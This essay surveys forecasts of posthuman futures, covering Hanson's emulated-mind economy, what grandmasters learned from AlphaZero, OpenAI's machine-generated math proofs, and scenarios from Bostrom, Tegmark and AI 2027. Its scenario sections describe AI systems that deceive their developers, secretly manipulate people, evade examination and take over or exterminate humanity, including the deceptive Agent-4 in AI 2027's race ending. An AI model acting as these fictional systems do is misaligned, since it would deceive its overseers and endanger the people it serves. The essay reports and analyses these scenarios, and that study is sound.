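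Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them to data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for 2000 with actual output, which grew 37-fold over the century. The simple formula predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred one only 22-fold, though its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed. Growth since 2000 has not sped up as his preferred model predicted. In that model, industry draws level with the older mode in 2020, by which time the economy should have been doubling about every twelve and a half years. It has grown by 3 or 4 per cent a year this century, which means it doubles about every twenty years.

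Hanson is less sure when the industrial era will end than how fast the economy will grow afterward. The era would have ended by 1996 if it had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, but it will end in about 2072 if it lasts for as many as the growth of brains.

### Factories that make workers

Hanson has a second argument for fast growth, which does not depend on prehistory. A factory today can make machines worth as much as its own in one to three months. The economy grows far more slowly because machines need workers. If a clothing firm doubles its sewing machines but hires no more tailors, the new machines stand idle. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that this limit would disappear if factories could make substitutes for almost all workers.

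Economists call this an AK model because output equals a constant, *A*, multiplied by the stock of capital, *K*. If capital produces its own value in goods every month and people reinvest everything, the stock doubles monthly. If they consume half, the stock grows by 50 per cent a month and doubles in about seven weeks. The model doesn't require machines to be cleverer than people or to be copies of them.

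In a list of ten criticisms for Econlib (2016), Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, such as planning rules, scarce materials and any essential task that ems do badly, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a country that removed the obstacles might soon dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib that monthly doubling requires people to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and put its probability at one in a million at most, even if ems exist.

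That is far too confident for an event with no precedent, but Caplan is right that the obstacles multiply. Twelve monthly doublings would raise output about 4,000-fold. If energy use rose in proportion, after a year it would equal nearly half of all the sunlight that strikes the earth, so a second year of such growth would require the economy to produce vastly more from each unit of energy. Planning would be less of a bottleneck than it seems, because a month lasts 83 years for an em running at a thousand times human speed. By its clock, the economy would grow by less than 1 per cent a year. The em would have ample time to design the next factory, but physical processes such as the setting of concrete would take as long as they do now.

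### Whether ems would stay human

Most of the book's detail about daily life depends on ems thinking and feeling much as people do. Caplan doubts they would. He asks why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life, and treat them as slaves. Stalin's nuclear scientists, for example, built a bomb quickly while working in fear of execution. In another post for Econlib (2016), Caplan adds that slave owners usually didn't know how much each slave could do, whereas the owner of an em could make a few dozen copies, threaten them and measure the results.

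In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers that slavery has been rare in history, and that docile workers and slaves are not especially productive today. He also points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless the scanners were willing to commit murder, they would need volunteers who expected good treatment. The need for consent would protect people only while they were deciding whether to be scanned. Once a file of someone's mind existed, a thief could copy it and ignore every promise made to that person.

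Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. In *Hanson's Predictions* (Bet On It), Caplan reports that he found it about 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson counts 19 clear verdicts, 12 of them against him. Six of the 12 follow from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots, and so would not form clans, disagree with one another or invent mental illnesses to get out of work. But Caplan agreed that firms could grow quickly by copying their best teams and that few humans could earn a wage in competition with ems. His verdicts therefore give a rough idea of which predictions depend on ems having human minds and which depend only on cheap labour and competition.

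Alexander accepts that ems would start out human but expects employers to alter them. Hanson allows for small "tweaks" to an em's mind. Alexander thinks these would soon include stimulants with no side effects and control over the parts of the brain that produce pleasure. A bored worker could then have the boredom removed. Alexander fears that competition would eventually strip out everything except work, until companies run by algorithms made goods only for other companies run by algorithms. If he is right, Hanson's two premises conflict, because competition would destroy the human psychology that Hanson's descriptions depend on.

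Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that much of this psychology is useful at work. People who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices problems, and love helps people form alliances. He points out that Alexander has a demanding job and still writes long essays, and doubts that Alexander would produce more if drugs made him forget about sex. He therefore expects competition to adapt the human mind instead of discarding it. This seems likely for the first ems, when nobody would understand brains well enough to redesign them. But engineers could test a change on a thousand copies and reload any that went wrong. An em that did the same work with a tenth less hardware would save its employer money, even if it could no longer fall in love. Hanson says he can offer no long-term assurances.

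Alexander also questions the method's record. Hanson cites the engineer John Watkins, who in 1900 predicted life a century later, as a successful forecaster, but Alexander judges only 8 of Watkins's 28 predictions even partly correct. Watkins expected peas the size of beets, and thought English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were unnecessary. Alexander compares the mistake about spelling to Hanson's habit of assuming that competition will select efficient institutions. Spelling reform would save schoolchildren a lot of time, but everyone who can already read has a reason to keep the old spelling. Em clans might keep inefficient customs for the same reason. The assumption is safer for wages, because an employer can cut them without anyone else's agreement.

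### Two years that last for millennia

Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two in human time, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. He makes little attempt to say what would follow. Human pensioners would probably live to see the end of the em era, so the important question for them is whether they would keep their property.

Hanson thinks it is reasonable to hope that ems would respect human property, because they would rely on the same laws to protect their own savings and would have friends and relatives among humans. Caplan replies that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be about 40 per cent. His figure requires a hundred generations in a year. At a thousand times human speed there would be about forty generations of 25 years, which lowers the chance to 18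 per cent a year. That is still alarming, although nobody knows whether 0.5 per cent is the right starting figure. Hanson answers that a reasonable hope is not a guarantee.

Caplan does not expect a massacre, because he thinks ems would be too docile. By this reasoning, more human-like minds would make the future more dangerous for people.

### Language models arrived first

Hanson expected emulation to come first partly because one can copy a brain without understanding it. He had also informally asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. Alexander objected that Hanson ignored surveys of hundreds of researchers, most of whom expected human-level AI within fifty years, and had no comparable survey of neuroscientists about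 emulation. He added that engineers built cars without imitating muscles.

Alexander was right that AI would come before ems. Language models are already in wide use, while neuroscientists are still very far from emulating a person. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map does not show how each neuron responds to its signals. Ems might still arrive, perhaps with help from AI, but they would enter an economy that already had cheap artificial workers.

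*The Age of Em* is a conditional forecast, so this does not refute it, but it does make the condition much less likely to hold. Hanson has kept the growth forecast but tied it less closely to ems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 post in which he expects the economy to begin doubling every few months or faster sometime in the next few centuries. He names AI as the most likely cause, either as emulations or as something more alien. The post is vaguer than the book about both the date and the speed.

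Many of Hanson's conclusions about labour apply to any mind that people can copy. Companies already start thousands of copies of a language model for short tasks and then shut them down, much as he imagined for spurs. They train one model at great expense and copy it, instead of training each worker separately. When a developer publishes a model so that anyone can run it, competing suppliers push its price down towards the cost of computing, as he predicted for em wages. A developer who keeps a model secret can charge more, as the lawyer could if she controlled all her copies. For the economy to double every month, machines would still have to replace nearly all human labour, including physical work.

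Hanson's account of sleep, marriage, clans and retirement does not carry over in the same way to language models, which don't get tired or save for old age and aren't paid. Their owners keep whatever they earn, which is closer to Caplan's picture, in which ems are human property and own nothing. Hanson's hope for ordinary people also loses some of its support. An em might protect a human's savings because he was her brother, but language models have no relatives, so people would have to rely on the law and on whatever concern for them developers had managed to train into the models.

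## What people can learn from machines that outplay them at chess

Hanson could describe ems in detail because he assumed that they would have human minds. Chess offers a small test of what people can know about a stronger player that works quite differently from them. Computers have outplayed the best humans since around the end of the 1990s, and some later programs learned to play without using records of human games. A weaker player may be able to predict what such a program will achieve. Learning chess ideas from it is harder but may also be possible.

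### Foreseeing the win without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict either man's moves. He can only guess the move he thinks best, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is still meaningful, because it leads him to expect Kasparov to win. He finds it remarkable that he can predict how a process will end without predicting any of its steps.

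In *Seq Rerun: Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, a reader replied that coins behave in the same way, though they aren't intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of a thousand tosses will come up heads. The reader is right that this sort of predictability is no sign of intelligence. But the forecast about the coin follows from the odds of each toss. Yudkowsky's odds for each move are the same for both players, so they can't favour either player, and his forecast must be based on something else.

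It can come from the players' past results, which chess organizations summarize as Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

When the ratings are equal, *d* is zero and the expected score is 0.5. With a lead of 800 points, the power of ten is 10^(−2), or 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Kasparov at his peak had roughly this lead over a good club player, who could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against him.

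The best Go programs are further ahead than that. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the formula, the best human would score about one point in 1,600 games against it. That score is an extrapolation, because people would lose every game and the program could get its rating only by playing other programs.

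Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Belief in Intelligence*, pointed out that we also need to know that Kasparov is trying to win. If he had taken a bribe to lose, his skill would only help him lose more convincingly. This assumption doesn't appear in the Elo formula because ratings come from games that both players were normally trying to win. Someone who had never heard of chess could use the ratings to predict results, but only while the players kept the same goal. We would have no such record for the first posthumans, so we would have to learn their goals another way. Under Bostrom's track hypothesis, we would infer them from what their makers value.

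Foreseeing the result is also more useful to a spectator than to a player. A spectator who knows that Kasparov will win can bet on him. Kasparov's opponent knows it just as well, but he can't prevent it unless he can foresee some of the moves.

### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that many human chess concepts had counterparts inside the program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

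AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers, which it uses to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. A search procedure then explores promising moves and replies several steps ahead and picks the line of play that turns out best. Schut and colleagues compared the chosen line with worse lines the search had considered. They assumed that some concept explained each choice and could be represented as a list of weights, one for each of the network's numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results should give a higher total throughout the chosen line than in the rejected ones, or a lower total if the plan was to avoid something. The researchers used the simplest weights that met this condition, with as many as possible close to zero. To find difficult ideas, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points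 apart, chose different moves.

This produced many candidate concepts, a lot of them familiar or useful in only one position. The researchers therefore checked whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they kept, it learned much more from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples improved it as much as at least 10,000 rounds of ordinary training would have. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

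To test for novelty, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from games between people. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's response to AlphaZero's positions than from its response to the human ones. This removed 27 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates. Grandmasters might already have known some of these, since a concept could pass the test simply because people rarely had occasion to use it.

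### Teaching four grandmasters

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each had to find the best move in puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The researchers next showed them the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculation. The grandmasters then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

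| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | 21 |

(The journal prints the fourth grandmaster's final score as 7 out of 15, but the gain it gives, and the preprint, fit 16.)

In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in front of the king. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, where Black could drive it back by pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps White, though it seems to waste a move, because the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. White can now give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster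 called AlphaZero's move "clever", and solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and two of the four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not fully capture this concept. If the grandmaster learned it, it was from examples, without anyone being able to state it completely. Hanson argued that posthumans could explain their concepts to us, but people may also be able to learn some concepts that nobody can yet put into words.

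The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three, and did worse on two. If gains and losses had been equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would have been gains about one time in eighteen. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But eight gains and two losses that net eleven puzzles vary too much for a standard error that small, and the usual calculation gives at least 0.3. The evidence for learning is therefore weaker than the published figure suggests. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

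The researchers also describe no control group of grandmasters who tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, or who saw answers to unrelated puzzles. Such a group would have shown how much people improve just by practising, and whether the second set was easier. The grandmasters might also have learned from the answers only that the right move was likely to look strange. The researchers reply that top players look for surprising moves anyway, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why the first grandmaster found none of the twelve at the start.

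A wrong answer didn't always mean that a grandmaster had failed to learn. Some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. Others seem to have fallen back on old habits. One grandmaster rejected a pawn advance because it seemed to let Black keep extra material, although AlphaZero gave more weight to space than to material in such positions.

The results make it fairly likely that very strong players can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered. They can't show how much people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts they could not teach to a program. If there are chess ideas that human minds cannot grasp, this method would probably not have shown them to a grandmaster.

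### Go players after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers many more people. In 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its most famous move. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost to a later version in 2017 and afterwards said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

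*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It uses a strong program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and compares that with the chance after the program's own choice. Scientific American reports that the quality of human decisions stayed about the same for 66 years and began to rise after 2016 and 2017. Players also tried new moves more often. Before AlphaGo, new moves were on average worse than familiar ones, but Shin and colleagues found that afterwards they were associated with better decisions.

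Players might have improved in those years for other reasons. *Computers and chess masters*, an article on chess and Go, describes a study that comes closer to having a control group. Korean players doing military service had no access to the new Go programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The article also reports that younger players gained more than older ones.

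What the players learned is less clear. A professional who memorized a program's favourite openings would make better moves by this measure without knowing why they were good. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched such a program's much more often since 2017, and suggests that people are copying its solutions. But copying could be a first step towards understanding, as it is for children learning to speak. Schut's experiment gives better evidence of what players learned, because the grandmasters had to solve positions they had not seen.

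Programs also improved faster than people did. The version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie lost 89 of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero a few months later. Human players can therefore learn a lot from programs and still fall further behind them.

### Proofs that nobody has yet digested

Until recently, games were a rare case in which people learned new strategies from machines. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 raise the question of whether people can also learn from machines in a subject where they don't yet know all the answers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. For many of the proofs,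 OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

To use Lean, somebody has to write both the theorem and its proof in symbols with exact meanings. Lean then checks that each line follows from earlier ones by permitted rules. If the proof passes, the theorem as written is almost certainly true, however strange or long the argument. But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem as written is the one mathematicians were interested in. If someone typed "greater than" where the original problem had "at least", Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

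Lean also can't supply an understanding of why the theorem is true. The first few odd numbers always add up to a square, as in 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A student can prove with one line of algebra that this continues forever, since *n*² plus the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, equals (*n* + 1)². She may accept the proof and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. If she then draws a square of dots and enlarges it by adding a row along the top, a column down one side and a dot in the corner, she can see that each new border needs the next odd number of dots.

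Klainerman gives a much deeper example. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained the result by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions. His theory shows which equations can be solved this way, such as *x*⁵ − 2 = 0, and which cannot, such as *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0. According to Klainerman, mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's own proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. He thinks a proof that depends on a machine checking a huge number of cases may establish a fact but teach us very little.

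Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without fully verifying them.

Mathematicians have reacted in very different ways. One result claimed in the manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. It would rule out zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them, but it would not prove the hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal". The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies,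 denied that the release advances the subject. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* quotes its appeal for a science that "centres human understanding". Klainerman reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, described his research field as "annihilated".

An academic writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) says that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Bad writing is a simpler explanation for this than an early encounter with a mind beyond our own. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* mentions researchers who found nonsensical explanations and formulas in the manuscripts. An expert may be unable to follow a paper because the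 idea is too deep or because the author has explained it badly, and people usually find out which by rewriting it.

Mathematicians seem to expect that they can learn from machine-generated proofs. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the Navier–Stokes problem with AI assistance, complained of pressure to publish before he and his collaborator had time to turn the generated proofs into readable arguments. Klainerman says he would welcome a machine that completed proofs for him, since he could then look for the essential ideas and develop them into a broader theory. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI claims that an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, which it published in May, has already inspired further work. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but mathematicians can check whether later papers use ideas from the disproof.

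The immediate difficulty is time. A specialist who spent a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need about fourteen years to read them all. A hundred specialists could do it in two months if they did nothing else and OpenAI published nothing more. Like Hutter's outsiders, mathematicians could fall behind even if they were able to understand every idea.

People can at least use a result before they understand it. If the proof checker Lean has verified a theorem and people have checked that it states what they intended, an engineer can rely on it as she relies on a table of logarithms. This lets us trust some of the work of a mind we can't follow, a possibility that Vinge's image of an opaque wall leaves out. But it works only for claims we can state exactly, and nobody knows how to write in Lean that a new constitution would make people freer.

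OpenAI's model also answered questions that people had already asked, mostly in terms they had already defined. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that within a few years AI would propose new conjectures and illuminating definitions too. Klainerman thinks this prediction is irresponsible. If Tsimerman is right, mathematicians may receive a correct proof about an object that no one has had a reason to think about. They could read every symbol of the object's definition without knowing why the object matters.

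### Where posthumans might be different

The rules of chess stayed the same while grandmasters studied AlphaZero. A player who doubts one of its bishop moves can set up the position and try every reply she can think of. If we abolished our courts or released an engineered microbe on a posthuman's advice, we could not restore the earlier situation and try again. The posthuman might also change the conditions our forecasts depended on, for instance by inventing a new source of energy.

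The gap in understanding between people and posthumans may also be much wider than the one between grandmasters and AlphaZero. The four grandmasters had spent most of their lives studying the same game as AlphaZero, and they found a quarter of its moves before they had seen any of its answers. Even the Go programs, which would win almost every time, exceed people in only one activity, on a board that anyone can see. A posthuman's idea might depend on a dozen earlier ideas that we also lacked. Examples might then teach us little, just as seeing four queen sacrifices wouldn't prepare someone who had never seen a chessboard to find a fifth.

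AlphaZero also could not hide its computations from the researchers. They could record every number in its network, stop it at any point and choose which positions to show their pupils. A posthuman might refuse such an examination, or teach us only ideas that made us easier to manage. We would need a way to check its lessons without relying on its honesty, as Lean lets us check proofs.

In chess, everyone also knows what counts as success. The grandmasters could accept a strange sacrifice once they saw that it led to a better position, because they wanted White to win. If a posthuman taught us to understand its plan just as well, we might know why each step was necessary and still not know whether we wanted the plan to succeed.

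## Optimistic and pessimistic scenarios from Bostrom, Tegmark and AI 2027

People can work out what they would want from posthumans by describing and comparing several possible futures, though a more detailed description can be wrong in more ways. Bostrom sorts futures by what happens to civilization in the very long run. The physicist Max Tegmark sorts them mainly by who ends up in charge. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, follows one path month by month and then gives it two endings.

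### Extinction, collapse, plateau and posthumanity

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) divides the possibilities into four families. In the first, people die out and leave no successors. In the second, civilization collapses and recovers again and again. In the third, technology reaches a *plateau* and stops improving before it has fundamentally changed human life. In the fourth, our descendants reach a posthuman condition, which requires at least one of the following:

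- More than a trillion persons are alive.
- Life expectancy exceeds 500 years.
- A large part of the population has cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum.
- Most people have almost complete control over what they see, hear and feel, most of the time.
- Psychological suffering has become rare.
- Something else has changed as profoundly as any of these.

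Unlike Bostrom's 2008 definition, which was about individuals, this one is about a whole society. A trillion people living in space colonies would meet it even if their bodies and minds were those of ordinary humans. A census could check the first two conditions. The third is harder to check because nobody has designed a test for minds above the human maximum, and the last depends on the judgment of whoever applies it. Bostrom admits that the definition is vague and arbitrary.

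Most of these conditions could hold in a very bad world. A trillion of Hanson's ems working for subsistence wages would satisfy the first, and a government that controlled what its subjects saw and heard might satisfy the last. Someone who predicts posthumanity in this sense could therefore be either an optimist or a pessimist.

Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who estimated a 30 per cent chance that humanity would not survive the next five centuries. He also reports that the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century, but Rees was writing about our present civilization, which could fall without everyone dying. Bostrom himself thought it would be a mistake to put the chance of an *existential disaster* below 25 per cent. This includes extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. He notes that people who think the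 danger is serious are more likely to write books about it, so the published estimates may be too high.

Bostrom doubts that recurrent collapse could go on indefinitely. Its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilization without ever killing everyone, and no civilization could ever learn to prevent it. Every collapse in history has been local, and other societies carried on.

### Why a plateau would probably end

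Bostrom thinks a plateau, in which life stays roughly as it is, is one of the less likely outcomes, although it sounds like the cautious prediction. He sees no law of physics that would stop technology at the right point. Technical difficulty might, but a problem that engineers can divide into manageable steps only takes longer to solve. Difficulty would also have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence separately, because any one of them might be enough to end the plateau.

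People could also decide to stop, but the decision would have to bind every country and secret laboratory for tens of thousands of years. A government might enforce it with mass surveillance or drugs that changed what people wanted, but Bostrom suggests that life under such controls might be different enough to count as posthuman.

He then considers longer periods. Suppose that in each century there is a chance *p* that civilization leaves the human range, either by rising above it or by dying out. The chance that it is still within the range after *n* centuries is

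(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance is 37 per cent after ten thousand years and about one in 23,000 after a hundred thousand. A smaller constant *p* only delays the result, but a *p* that keeps falling quickly could prevent it. If *p* began at 1 per cent and halved every century, a plateau would have a 98 per cent chance of lasting forever. Bostrom allows for something like this when he writes that a very stable political system, supported by surveillance and control of the population, might preserve itself in complete stasis. This makes a plateau more likely to last than a cycle of collapses, since the upheaval of each collapse gives civilization a new chance to leave the range.

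The argument relies on probability and on a broad claim about technology that Bostrom calls the *Technological Completion Conjecture*. According to this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them, unless research effectively ceases. A forecast about the distant future can therefore be more reliable than one about next year, just as a taxi passenger's destination may be easier to predict than the route.

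But we cannot infer from the argument whether humanity will leave the plateau by becoming posthuman or by going extinct. The longer the period, the greater the chance that each will have happened at some point. A plateau that ends in the year 9000 also matters little to anyone now alive. Anyone who wants to know what their grandchildren's lives will be like needs a different kind of scenario.

### Twelve outcomes, sorted by power and survival

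In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes twelve possible outcomes of AI development. He wants readers to decide which they prefer, because people who do not know what they want are unlikely to get it. He chose the outcomes to span the range of possibilities but says the list is not complete. The table regroups them; they also appear in a short guide, *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017).

| Outcome | Who holds power | Do humans survive? |
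|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Many superintelligent AIs, which respect property rights | Yes, at least for a time |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI, openly | Yes |
| Protector god | One AI, in secret | Yes |
| Zookeeper | One AI | Some do |
| Gatekeeper | Humans, but an AI stops them building another superintelligence | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads, with no superintelligence | Yes |
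| Enslaved god | The humans who control an AI | Yes, unless they misuse it or it escapes |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Yes |
| Reversion | Humans who have given up advanced technology | Yes |
| Conquerors | AI | No |
| Descendants | AI | No, but they die out gently |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | No |

Sorting the scenarios only by whether humanity survives hides differences in who holds power. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists the outcomes by their consequences for people and groups Tegmark's libertarian and egalitarian utopias together as peaceful coexistence with or without private property. But in the libertarian utopia, AIs are so powerful that nobody could stop them from ignoring human property, and Tegmark asks why they would respect it for thousands of years when they need nothing from people. In the egalitarian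 utopia, people are in charge because superintelligence doesn't exist, and he asks what would prevent it from being developed.

One of Tegmark's more hopeful scenarios is the protector god, an almost all-knowing AI that looks after people in secret because they are happier if they feel in control of their lives. It might have given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s, or it might prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that everyone takes for luck. To stay hidden, it has to let some suffering happen. Tegmark compares this with British codebreakers in the Second World War, who let some German attacks on convoys succeed so that the Germans would not discover that Britain could read their messages. The AI must also withhold technology that people could not plausibly have invented.

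Whether this is a good future depends on whether it matters that people's sense of control is false. A mother whose child dies of a disease the AI could have cured might not accept that the secrecy was worth it, but she could never object because she wouldn't know the AI existed.

In the most pessimistic scenario, AI conquers and kills everyone. Tegmark imagines elephants a hundred thousand years ago wondering whether the newly evolved humans might wipe them out. They could not have guessed that people would carve their tusks into status symbols or shoot them with metal bullets. He thinks a superintelligence that decided to exterminate us would succeed quickly, probably by a method we would not understand in time. He predicts the outcome but not the steps, just as Yudkowsky can forecast that Kasparov will win a chess game but not which moves he will make. The prediction depends on the machine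 having a goal that our survival obstructs.

That goal might be as trivial as Bostrom's park benches. In one of Tegmark's examples, adapted from the roboticist Hans Moravec, people receive a computer program by radio from another civilization and run it. The program takes over the solar system and builds gigantic antennas just to send the same message to other civilizations, while the last humans die believing that it must be doing something magnificent.

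The descendants scenario divides people more than either of these. AIs give an adorable robot child to every couple or single person who wants one, and the child learns from its parents and makes them proud. People have fewer human children and gradually disappear, feeling that they are the luckiest generation in history. Moravec welcomed a future in which our machines, like natural children, seek their own fortunes while we fade away.

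Critics might reply that machines are not conscious and so can't be descendants. Tegmark adds that the descendants and conquerors outcomes differ in how the last humans are treated and what they believe, but the billions of years afterwards might be identical. The robots could be waiting for people to die happily before they turn the galaxy into paper clips. The human parents' contentment is poor evidence against this, because a superintelligence that wanted to deceive them could easily make them content. Even if the robots were sincere and conscious, someone might still consider it a great loss that no human being would ever again hear music or fall in love.

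### AI 2027 and its two endings

Tegmark describes endings but says little about how they would come about. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives a dated sequence of events. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, who had reviewed Hanson's book on ems. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems mainly to speed up research on the next ones. By early 2026 these systems make its research 50% faster. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a program that writes code better than any person, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Research still goes only about four times as fast as it would without AI, because experiments have to wait for available computers.

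By September 2027, a successor called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies think about fifty times as fast as people and make a year's progress every week. Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, while a Chinese rival is only a few months behind.

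In the *race* ending, the committee lets work with Agent-4 continue. Agent-4 designs a superintelligence loyal to itself, which charms and advises politicians until they trust it with the economy and the army. The superintelligence makes a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with germs that spread undetected before it triggers them. In the *slowdown* ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, confirms that it has been lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain builds new systems that reason in plain English so researchers can follow their reasoning, and the United States later makes a deal with China. People survive and grow rich, but a very small group controls the superintelligence for a time. *AI 2027* does not recommend everything its characters do in this ending.

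Before superintelligence arrives, AI 2027 gives figures for chips, copies and speeds that readers can compare with existing trends. After that, most of the events it describes are actions a superintelligence has chosen. The entries also cover longer periods, with one each for 2028, 2029 and 2030 in the race ending, and whole years after November 2028 in the slowdown ending. AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much less certain beyond 2026. It calls predicting superhuman AI an impossible task, like predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027.

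The later events in AI 2027 are still vivid. Tegmark says only that we would probably not understand how an AI killed us, whereas the race ending describes the weapon and what sets it off. No trend makes this method more likely than many others. The story needed some method to reach its ending, and any method would have looked more certain than it was.

### How far behind its dates the story is

In February 2026, AI 2027's authors graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated very roughly that the quantities it had forecast were growing at 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, AI 2027 predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on a standard test of repairing software by the middle of 2025, but the best score that summer was about 75 per cent. They judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule.

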